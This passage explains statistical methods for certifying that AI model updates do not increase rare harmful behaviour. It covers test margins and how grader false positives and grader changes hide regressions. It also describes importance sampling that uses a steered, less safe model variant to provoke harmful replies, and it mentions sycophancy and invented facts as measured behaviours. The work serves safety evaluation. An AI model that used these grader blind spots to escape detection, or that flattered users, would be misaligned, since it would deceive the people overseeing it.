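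One way to reduce the testing needed is to choose one candidate using separate development data and test only that one. Another is to test the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. If a candidate fails and the developer repairs it, the repaired version is a new candidate and needs either new test data or a plan, made in advance, that allows for repeated attempts.

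Selection is less of a problem when it affected only the baseline. Suppose a developer trained several models, kept the one that scored best on a set of questions, and now wants to reuse those scores to test an update. The chosen model's score probably benefited from luck and so overstates how good it is, which makes the update look worse by comparison. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that an exact paired test can reuse the old scores and still certify a false improvement at most 5% of the time.

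Reuse also saves money, because only the new model has to answer the old questions. In one of Chen and Li's examples, 256 new evaluations give 256 pairs instead of 128. The proof assumes that the developer fixed the training recipe for each possible update before seeing the scores. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because the developer used the same questions to choose the update.

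### Why the digit-recognition tests kept the old model

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real data, using small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In each of ten runs, they continued the training and proposed a new version. To be accepted, it could be no more than 3 percentage points less accurate on any digit. The procedure rejected the new version and kept the old model in all ten runs, even though the new version was slightly more accurate on average in five of them.

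The tests had 35 to 37 images of each digit. Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guaranteed error bar from the range of possible scores alone. With 36 images, that error bar is about 41 percentage points. To pass, a new version had to score about 38 points higher than the old one on every digit, which is impossible when the old one is right more than 90% of the time. Even if the observed accuracies were equal, passing would take about 6,658 images of each digit.

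Part of the problem was the choice of test, because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how often the two versions agree. If one version was right and the other wrong on 5% of images, the usual normal approximation would need only about 150 images of each digit for an error bar of 3 percentage points.

The difference is far larger for rare harm. If both versions have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the error bar must also be 1 in 100,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60 billion prompts, while the normal approximation requires about 540,000. A developer certifying rare behaviour therefore needs a test that takes advantage of its rarity.

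### Equivalence tests

A developer who wants to reduce harm has no reason to fail a candidate for being too safe. But sometimes a change in either direction is unwelcome, as when someone compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and wants its behaviour to stay the same. An *equivalence test* passes only if the data rule out both an increase and a decrease larger than the margin.

The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a worsening of $m$ or more and the other to rule out an improvement of $m$ or more. With a 5% error rate for each, both succeed when

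$$|\hat\delta| \le m - 1.645\,SE.$$

If the true difference is zero, $\hat\delta/SE$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the probability of passing is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{SE}-1.645\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For 80% power, $\Phi$ must equal 0.90, which requires $m/SE = 1.645 + 1.282$. Squaring the sum gives 8.564, so the sample size is

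$$n = \frac{8.564\,(p_b+p_c)}{m^2}.$$

A non-inferiority test can fail in only one way, so $\Phi$ needs to equal only 0.80. The second quantile is then 0.842 instead of 1.282, and the multiplier is 6.183. Testing for equivalence takes about 39% more replies than testing for non-inferiority. Lakens gives the same formula for equivalence, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) uses the same larger quantile when the true difference is zero.

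*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) tabulates the number of questions needed to certify that a compressed model is equivalent to the original. The tables assume a true difference of zero and are meant to give 80% power, but their formula uses 0.842 as the quantile for power, which gives an equivalence test only about 60% power. An appendix justifies the one-sided quantile for the error rate (1.645) but not the one for power.

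For MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Singh calculates that certifying equivalence within a margin of 2 percentage points takes 2,164 questions. The correct number is about 3,000. Singh's figures are right for non-inferiority, which is the more relevant test for harm. Singh also concludes that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more data than certifying equivalence. With the correct quantile, certifying equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting that difference with an ordinary two-sided test.

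### Opposite changes that cancel out

Two versions can have the same average score and still behave differently on many prompts. Singh analysed 1,707 published comparisons between an original model and a compressed one, each on one task. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models got different questions right.

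The most extreme case was a geography test with 198 questions. The compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got another 34 right that the original had missed. Its accuracy was the same as before, although more than a third of the results had changed.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number that came from the results. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim. The main fault was therefore that readers had no stated standard and no data with which to check the claims. Sample size was less of a problem. Of the 11 claims that gave enough information to check, ten had enough questions for a margin of 2 points, and the corrected formula would not change that count.

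A candidate can pass a safety test as no worse overall while introducing a new harm, because a reduction in another harm can cancel it out. Suppose an update removes a fault that affects 1 reply in 10,000 and adds another that affects a different 1 in 10,000. The total rate is unchanged, so the candidate will usually pass a large enough non-inferiority test. If the new fault is more serious, users are worse off. To prevent this, a developer can set a separate margin for each kind of harm and require the candidate to pass on all of them.

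Averages over several models can mislead in the same way. Gringras found that one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's score by 18.8 points on the same questions.

A developer can also bound the net worsening by measuring how often the two versions' outputs differ. If both versions give the same output on a prompt, neither is worse on it, so the net worsening cannot exceed the share of prompts on which they differ. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to reduce labelling. If that share is below the allowed margin, the candidate passes without anyone judging which outputs are correct. Otherwise, people need to label only a sample of the prompts on which the versions differ. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels.

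Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, test updates meant to change some behaviour. The developer declares before training which kinds of input the update should affect, and the test then checks that the share of decisions that change elsewhere stays within a limit. One update, meant to improve medical answers, raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. Usama and Qadir could certify that no more than 5% of decisions changed outside the declared area when they also trained updates to imitate the old model on other inputs.

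These methods work best when a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Two free-text replies to the same prompt almost always differ in wording, and Balachandran's guarantees don't cover open-ended text that a judge has to assess. Usama and Qadir found that processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat replies. They could not certify any of their updates on open-ended chat. A 5% limit would also be far too loose for rare harm, because it would allow 5,000 of every 100,000 decisions to change.

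### Setting a margin for rare harm

Singh and Gringras both use a margin of 2 percentage points, which can be reasonable on benchmarks where models often fail but is almost meaningless for rare harm. If the baseline's rate is 1 in 100,000, a 2-point margin permits a rise to about 2,000 in 100,000. At a million replies a day, that would mean about 20,000 incidents a day instead of 10. The test would also be very easy to pass, because 149 clean replies are enough to show with 95% confidence that the candidate's rate is below 2%.

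The margin should instead reflect how much extra harm the developer would accept. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day and the developer will accept at most 10 additional incidents. The margin is then 1 in 100,000. If the baseline's rate is also 1 in 100,000, the test has to rule out a doubling. When the two versions are in truth equally harmful, the number of replies needed from each is

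$$n = \frac{6.183 \times 0.00002}{0.00001^2} \approx 1.2 \text{ million}.$$

| Largest acceptable rate, if the baseline's is 1 in 100,000 | Margin | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 124 million |
| 1.5 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.9 million |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 million |

The required sample size depends on the candidate's true rate of harmful behaviour as well as on the margin. With a margin of 1 in 100,000, a candidate that has halved the rate needs only about 410,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that has raised the rate to 1.5 in 100,000 is still acceptable, but needs about 6.2 million from each. Using old logs to supply ten baseline replies for each candidate reply reduces the number of new replies needed for an equally harmful candidate from 1.2 million to about 680,000.

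If a test is too small to certify the candidate at the margin that the harm justifies, it is better to report that than to widen the margin to fit the budget. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. In a test for harm, this would let the budget determine how much harm is acceptable. A developer who can afford only 10,000 replies from the candidate cannot push the upper bound on its rate of harmful behaviour below about 3 in 10,000. Against a baseline of 1 in 100,000, the margin would have to allow roughly a thirtyfold increase.

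A developer can state the margin as a difference in rates, as above, or as a ratio, such as "less than twice the baseline's rate". A difference converts directly into a number of extra incidents, but a single value rarely suits every behaviour. In the deployment data of Williams and colleagues, the rates ranged from about 0.1 to more than 300 per 100,000. With a margin of 1 per 100,000, a behaviour with a rate of 0.1 could rise to 1.1, eleven times the baseline. For a behaviour with a rate of 322, the test would have to rule out a relative increase of 0.3%, which would take about 400 million replies from each version.

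Ratio margins adjust to the baseline's rate but don't account for the number of people affected. At a million replies a day, a doubling from 0.1 per 100,000 adds one incident a day, while a doubling from 322 per 100,000 adds 3,220. Ruling out a doubling from 1 in 100,000 with a ratio margin also takes about 2.6 million replies from each version, roughly twice as many as with the fixed margin. This is because the limit is twice the baseline's measured rate, which doubles any error in that measurement.

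A ratio margin does not work when the baseline never shows the behaviour. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the candidate would also have to never show it, and no finite sample can establish that. The same problem arises if the baseline's true rate is above zero but its sample contains no cases. With equal samples and a maximum ratio of two, a candidate with no harmful replies can pass only if the baseline has at least three harmful replies. If neither sample contains any, the candidate fails, however large the samples are.

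An absolute margin still works here. If the candidate gives 300,000 replies without the behaviour, there is 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 100,000, and therefore that it exceeds the baseline's rate by less than that. A developer can therefore use ratio margins for behaviours that the baseline shows often enough to measure and absolute margins for the others, as long as it chooses between them before the test.

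Even a well-chosen margin can permit a large increase over many updates. If each of ten updates adds 1 in 100,000, a rate that started at 1 in 100,000 ends at 11 in 100,000, although no update exceeded its margin. With a ratio margin of two, ten updates could raise the rate almost 1,024-fold. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every candidate with a fixed earlier version or limiting the total increase across updates. The risk of a wrong certificate also builds up. If ten candidates each have a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one such error is about 40%. Dividing a single 5% error allowance among all the planned releases addresses this, but makes each test larger.

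## How grading errors limit what can be detected

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Real graders miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones. When a behaviour is rare, false flags weaken a test far more than misses do, because almost every reply is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

### The false-positive floor

A grader's *recall*, $s$, is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the behaviour rate is $r$, the share of all replies that the grader flags is

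$$q = s\,r + f(1-r).$$

Suppose the behaviour rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. A million replies will contain about 10 harmful ones, of which the grader will flag about 9. It will also flag about 1,000 harmless replies. More than 99% of the flags are therefore false, and a model that never showed the behaviour would receive almost as many. A developer who treats every flag as a real case cannot bring the upper bound on the behaviour rate much below the false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, however large the sample.

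If the candidate doubles the behaviour rate, the number of flags per million replies rises only from about 1,009 to 1,018. Putting these flag rates into the formula for comparing two versions gives a sample of about 155 million replies from each, against 1.9 million with a perfect grader. For rare behaviours the formula becomes approximately

$$n = \frac{6.183\,[\,2f + s(p_b+p_c)\,]}{s^2(p_c-p_b)^2}.$$

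The table applies it to the same doubling, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, with recall at 90% throughout.

| False-positive rate | False flags per million replies | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 155 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1.5 billion |

Imperfect recall increases the required sample less than false positives do. With no false positives, 90% recall raises the required sample by about 11%, and 50% recall doubles it. The required sample depends most on whether the false-positive rate is well above the behaviour rate or close to it.

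Grading errors also distort estimates of rare violations in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the daily share of views that go to policy-violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the true share is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the flags are false. If the grader also catches 90% of the violating content, the measured share is 90% too high.

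Pinterest therefore tunes its grading instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. It treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until it has regraded the same items and experts have checked the most influential flags. The company keeps its real rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close those rates are to the floor.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

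If the developer knows both error rates, it can solve the flag-rate equation for the behaviour rate. Collecting the terms in $r$ gives $q = f + (s-f)\,r$, and so

$$r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example, the flag rate is 100.9 per 100,000. Subtracting the 100 false flags and dividing by 0.899 recovers the true rate of 1 per 100,000.

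The correction removes the bias but does not reduce the random variation. The number of flags in a million replies has a standard deviation of about 32. Subtracting a constant does not change this, and dividing by 0.899 increases it slightly. The corrected estimate therefore averages 10 harmful replies per million, with a standard error of 35, and would be negative in nearly 40% of tests. When the developer compares two versions, the correction divides both the difference and its standard error by the same number, so the p-value does not change and the developer still needs 155 million replies from each version.

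In practice the developer also has to estimate the error rates from human labels. Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q) + \hat r^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s) + (1-\hat r)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat s-\hat f)^2}.$$

When the behaviour is rare, the uncertainty about recall is multiplied by $\hat r^2$, which is tiny, while the uncertainty about the false-positive rate is multiplied by almost 1. Suppose people label 100 harmful replies to estimate recall and 10,000 harmless ones to estimate the false-positive rate. The recall estimate adds an error of about 3% of the true behaviour rate, while the false-positive estimate adds an error 35 times as large as the true rate.

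To reduce that second error to half the true rate, people would have to label about 49 million harmless replies. They could get the same precision without a grader by labelling 400,000 random replies, if they made no mistakes.

Very small calibration samples can make the correction meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checked whether AI-recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval that reflects the grader's errors, which would show how uncertain such an estimate is.

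*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into a certification test. The test converts the highest acceptable behaviour rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lowers that limit to allow for chance variation in the flags and in both estimated error rates. This keeps the risk of certifying a bad model at the chosen level, but it can also make certification very unlikely for any model. If the highest acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 and the example grader's false-positive rate is estimated from 10,000 harmless replies, even a candidate that never shows the behaviour would pass only about 5% of the time.

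### Getting more from human labels

Other methods use the human labels more efficiently. *Prediction-powered inference* averages the grader's labels over a large sample and subtracts the grader's average error on a smaller sample that people have also labelled. A refinement, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on human votes between replies from Claude Opus 4 and another model. They kept 10% of the votes, roughly 40 to 50 per comparison, and used a language model's verdicts for the rest. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and two equivalent methods. With the Rogan–Gladen correction they were 76 to 96 points wide, so we learn almost nothing from them about a rate that must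 lie between 0 and 100%.

These win rates were close to 50%, and the simulations in the same study covered rates from 10% to 90%. For rare harm the advantage nearly disappears. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for how much the grader's labels can reduce the variance of an estimate based on human labels alone. For PPI++ and its equivalents, the largest possible reduction is the squared correlation between the two kinds of label,

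$$\frac{(s-f)^2\,r(1-r)}{q(1-q)}.$$

With the grader from the example, this is 88% when the behaviour rate is 1 in 10, but only 0.8% when it is 1 in 100,000. At the lower rate, people would have to label almost as many randomly chosen replies as they would without the grader.

Shen and colleagues get somewhat more accurate estimates from few labels by restricting the grader's error rates to plausible ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also treated the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately. By their formula, at a behaviour rate of 1 in 100,000, a wrong assumption about the false-positive rate causes about 100,000 times as much bias as an equally large mistake about recall.

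### Two-stage grading

Human labels are far more useful when people read the flagged replies instead of a random sample. In two-stage grading, a cheap grader screens every reply, and a stronger grader or a person reviews only the flags. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the only errors left are the harmful replies that the first grader missed. Detecting the doubling then takes about 2.1 million replies from each version instead of 155 million. The reviewer reads about 4,200 flagged replies in total, compared with 3.7 million if people labelled everything by hand.

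Even a reviewer that wrongly confirms 1 in 100 false flags lowers the overall false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the test then requires about 3.6 million replies from each version. But a reviewer's error rate on ordinary replies does not reliably predict its error rate on flagged ones, because different graders are likely to misjudge the same replies.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which one automated grader was confidently wrong. The middle verdict of a panel of three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of them. If a second stage confirmed false flags at that rate, the required sample would fall only from 155 million to about 135 million.

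Human reviewers make mistakes too. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three trained reviewers was clearly more accurate than a single review. Reviewers should not see the first grader's verdict, which can sway them, or know which model version produced the reply.

Reviewing flagged replies cannot recover the harmful replies the first stage missed. After a perfect review, the confirmed rate is $s\,r$. Nine confirmed cases per million could mean 10 harmful replies per million with 90% recall, or 90 per million with 10% recall. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients who have tested positive.

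People can check for missed harm by reading a sample of unflagged replies. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did this for graders that look for factual errors in answers based on source documents. It found no missed errors in the sample, which put an upper bound of about 10% on the share of unflagged answers with an error. That bound can be informative when errors are common. For rare harm, finding none in 1,000 unflagged replies would show only that the grader misses harm in fewer than 3 in 1,000 replies, and that limit is 300 times the total rate of the behaviour in the example.

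The same study also reviewed 25 flags that looked like false positives because the answers had avoided the error the researchers had planted. Twenty-two of those answers contained a different, real error. A developer therefore needs to give graders and reviewers the same definition of the behaviour before counting their mistakes.

A more practical way to estimate recall is to run the first-stage grader on replies already known to be harmful, from past incidents or adversarial prompts. If it flags 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 82% to 95%. This estimate applies only to harm that resembles those examples, and a new kind of harm may not resemble them.

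The developer can also set the first stage to flag replies more readily. Suppose this raises recall from 90% to 99% but also raises the false-positive rate to 1 in 100. The required sample falls by only about 9%, while the number of flags to review rises ninefold. The extra review is worthwhile mainly because the replies missed at 90% recall may have something in common, such as a language or an indirect style, in which case the test would miss a whole category of harm.

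### A grader that flagged nothing

In two-stage review, reviewers have nothing to check if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check for failed conversations reported none, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Defects found across the project included wrong shopping carts and orders that customers could not confirm.

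The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help when no replies are flagged ($q = 0$), because its numerator is then zero or negative and the corrected estimate is no higher than zero, whatever the true rate. A sample with no flags bounds the behaviour rate only if the developer has separate evidence of recall. If 30,000 replies produce no flags, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.1 in 10,000 with 90% recall and 5 in 10,000 with 20% recall. If recall could be zero, the sample gives no upper bound.

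The language model that graded the conversations detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the model scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its instructions had no suitable category. None of the notes led to a reported failure, because the check responded only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the model's scores.

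The test conversations deliberately included many difficult orders, so the share of defects missed in ordinary use may be lower. But the human count is probably also too low. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

A developer can catch this kind of fault with little effort by inserting known harmful replies at the start of the grading process and checking that the final report counts them. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed that its scores were not being used.

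### When the grader changes or treats the versions differently

A comparison of flag rates measures the difference between two versions only if the grader makes the same errors on both. Let $f_b$ and $f_c$ be its false-positive rates on the baseline and the candidate, and $s_b$ and $s_c$ its recall. For rare behaviours,

$$q_c - q_b \approx (s_c\,p_c - s_b\,p_b) + (f_c - f_b).$$

In the example, a true doubling adds 9 flags per million replies. If the false-positive rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 in 1,000, that adds 100 flags per million, and a large test will falsely show a regression. If the rate instead falls by 1%, 10 flags per million disappear, which hides the doubling. A larger sample does not fix either problem.

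A grader with high overall accuracy can therefore still bias a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the bias depends on how the grader's errors differ between the two groups, and recommends checking the grader on the particular comparison it will be used for. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also finds comparisons more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

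Differences in style can be enough to make a grader less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders of harmful content became less accurate when the models and attacks differed from those developers had used to validate them. The study's human labellers read only replies that an automated grader had flagged, so the study could not measure how much harm that grader missed.

Replacing the grader between tests can cause larger shifts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), successive versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. A newer grader is also not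 necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as graders and found no reliable improvement from one to the next.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader on a fixed set of examples before relying on it, using about 200 requests. The result shows whether to adjust the new scores, regrade the old material or reject the new grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 20 fixed essays were enough to catch four of five shifts. Such small sets work when scores change on most items, but a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.0 to 1.1 in 1,000 affects only one reply in 10,000, so a set of 200 would almost certainly contain no affected replies. The developer can instead run both graders on a million stored replies and have people review the roughly 100 or more cases where they disagree.

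If the grader has changed, the remedy is the same as for old logs, which is to regrade both versions with a single frozen grader. This requires continued access to the grader, which an outside provider may not offer. During the essay study, one provider withdrew access to a model the researchers were using.

A frozen grader can still make errors at different rates on the two versions because their outputs differ in style, so the developer also needs fresh human labels for both. Reviewing every flag from each version removes the difference in false positives. The developer needs to check recall separately, because if it falls from 90% on the baseline to 45% on the candidate, a doubling of the behaviour rate leaves the number of confirmed cases unchanged.

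About 20 known harmful replies from each version would be enough to detect so large a drop, but detecting a fall to 80% would take about 155 from each. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 replies, about 15 million ordinary replies would contain 155 harmful ones, and people would have to find them without relying on the grader. Developers will usually have to provoke harmful replies with adversarial prompts instead, and assume that the grader recognises these about as well as it recognises harm in ordinary use.

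## Importance sampling and other ways to reach rare events sooner

Even with a perfect grader, an accurate estimate of a rare behaviour's rate takes a very large sample. With $n$ independent replies, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}.$$

If a model gives harmful replies at rate $r$, a sample of $n$ replies will contain $nr$ harmful ones on average. Estimating $r$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful replies, so Owen's lecture *Monte Carlo* (2018) gives the rule of thumb $n \approx 100/r$. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 10 million replies, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure. This is more than 30 times the 300,000 replies, all harmless, needed to put an upper bound at that rate.

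Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of replies a developer needs to test. The developer draws replies from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two distributions. How well this works depends on how closely the proposal matches the harm that the real model produces.

### How the reweighting works

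Take one prompt. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$, $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal gives it, and $h(y)$ equal 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The rate of harmful replies is

$$r = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the proposal, in which each harmful reply counts with a weight of $w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)$. So the developer draws $n$ replies from the proposal and calculates

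$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i).$$

A reply that the proposal gives a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average provided that the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the model can. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y \frac{P(y)^2\,h(y)}{Q(y)} - r^2\right).$$

This sum becomes very large if the proposal hardly ever gives a harmful reply that the model gives fairly often. The ideal proposal is $Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/r$, which gives only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight is then $r$, and the variance is zero. Nobody can use it, because it requires knowing $r$ in advance, but it is the standard to aim for.

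Suppose a model answers a request by giving direct instructions 8 times in a million and by putting the same instructions in a story 2 times in a million. The proposal distribution produces each kind of reply 10% of the time.

| Reply | Model's probability | Proposal's probability | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,990 in a million | 80% | 1.25 | 800 |
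| Harmful, direct | 8 in a million | 10% | 0.00008 | 100 |
| Harmful, in a story | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 100 |

With these counts, the weights of the harmful replies add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate, 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is 7.6%, and matching it by sampling from the model itself would take about 17 million replies. The example makes the method look better than it would in practice, because it gives all replies of one kind the same weight, while real weights vary with the wording.

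A common measure of that variation is the effective sample size,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single draw dominates. For the 200 harmful replies in the example it is 147. Calculated over all 1,000 draws it is about 800, but that figure describes almost nothing except the harmless replies. Owen adds a caution about the formula, which treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcome, when in importance sampling the two are linked.

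Owen also shows how a sensible-looking proposal can go wrong. The example estimates the probability that a ten-step software project takes more than 70 days, when the steps have random durations and the whole project takes about 18 days on average. This happened twice in 10,000 plain simulations. Making every step four times as long on average produced plenty of late projects, but the effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and one draw carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four steps that determine the finishing date worked far better. With 200,000 draws, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling. The estimate from the plain simulations, 2 in 10,000, was about six times too high.

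A theorem in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives roughly the number of draws a proposal needs. Let $D$ be the average of $\ln(w(y)/r)$ over the harmful replies that the model itself would write. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Under fairly general conditions, the required sample size is of the order of $e^D$. Plain sampling has $w = 1$, so $e^D$ is $1/r$, or 100,000 in the example. For the proposal in the table, $e^D$ is about 6. The bounds in the theorems are very loose, so the result gives an order of magnitude but can't be used to plan an exact sample size.

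Importance sampling does not lower the false-positive floor. On average, false flags raise the estimate by the grader's false-positive rate, as they do in plain sampling. In the example, wrongly flagging one harmless reply adds 1.25 to the sum of the weights and makes the estimate about 126 times too high. The advantage is that there are only about 200 flags in total, so people can read them all.

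### Single tokens from small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the problem in very small language models, with one, two and four layers. The "behaviour" was producing one particular token next. Randomness in the model's output was switched off, so all the chance was in the input, a string of tokens drawn independently from a list, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish. These restrictions made it possible to measure the true probabilities by brute force, with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each case. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

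Wu and Hilton tried two ways of building the proposal. One makes each input token more likely if, on average, it raises the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs that favours those with a high score, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. The random walk did better on the largest model. Both beat methods that fit a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to the rare event.

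The estimates were still rough. On the four-layer model, the random walk's average error score was 1.48, compared with 2.62 for the best constant guess. A single estimate would score 1.48 if it were 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high. The random walk's score would have been worse without a correction that a tester could not make. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew.

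They also point out that importance sampling, like every method of this kind, fails when it can't find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to an input. The probability of a particular code is still easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole replies. For the proposal distribution, they use a less safe variant of the model under test, made by altering its internal activity as it writes so that it refuses less often. The variant shares the original's knowledge and style, so the original might plausibly have written the same harmful replies.

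The variant must still stay close to the original, because the weight of a reply is a product with one factor for every token. If their log probabilities differ by an average of only 0.05 per token, a 400-token reply adds 20 to $D$ and multiplies the required sample by nearly 500 million. Angell and colleagues use two methods to keep the distributions close. The variant can write just the opening tokens and let the original finish, so that the later tokens have the same probability under both and don't affect the weight. Alternatively, the software can mix the two models' probabilities at each token. Mixing guarantees that no weight is infinite, but with equal shares over 30 tokens, a weight could still be as high as about a billion.

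Making the variant less safe produces more harmful replies but also more uneven weights, so an intermediate setting works best. To find it, Angell and colleagues sampled replies to a tenth of the requests under many random settings. They weighted the harmful replies by how likely the original model was to produce them, then chose the setting that gave those weighted replies the highest probability. They used that one setting for every request.

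They tested the method on the five open models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain replies per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws, whereas 500 plain replies would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply at that rate. The method also did at least as well as plain sampling in estimating how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

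These comparisons leave out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 plain samples, so they test the method only where plain sampling also works, at rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Near that limit, the plain estimates are poor. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, and if it does, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are far below that limit, down to 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible plain sample could check them.

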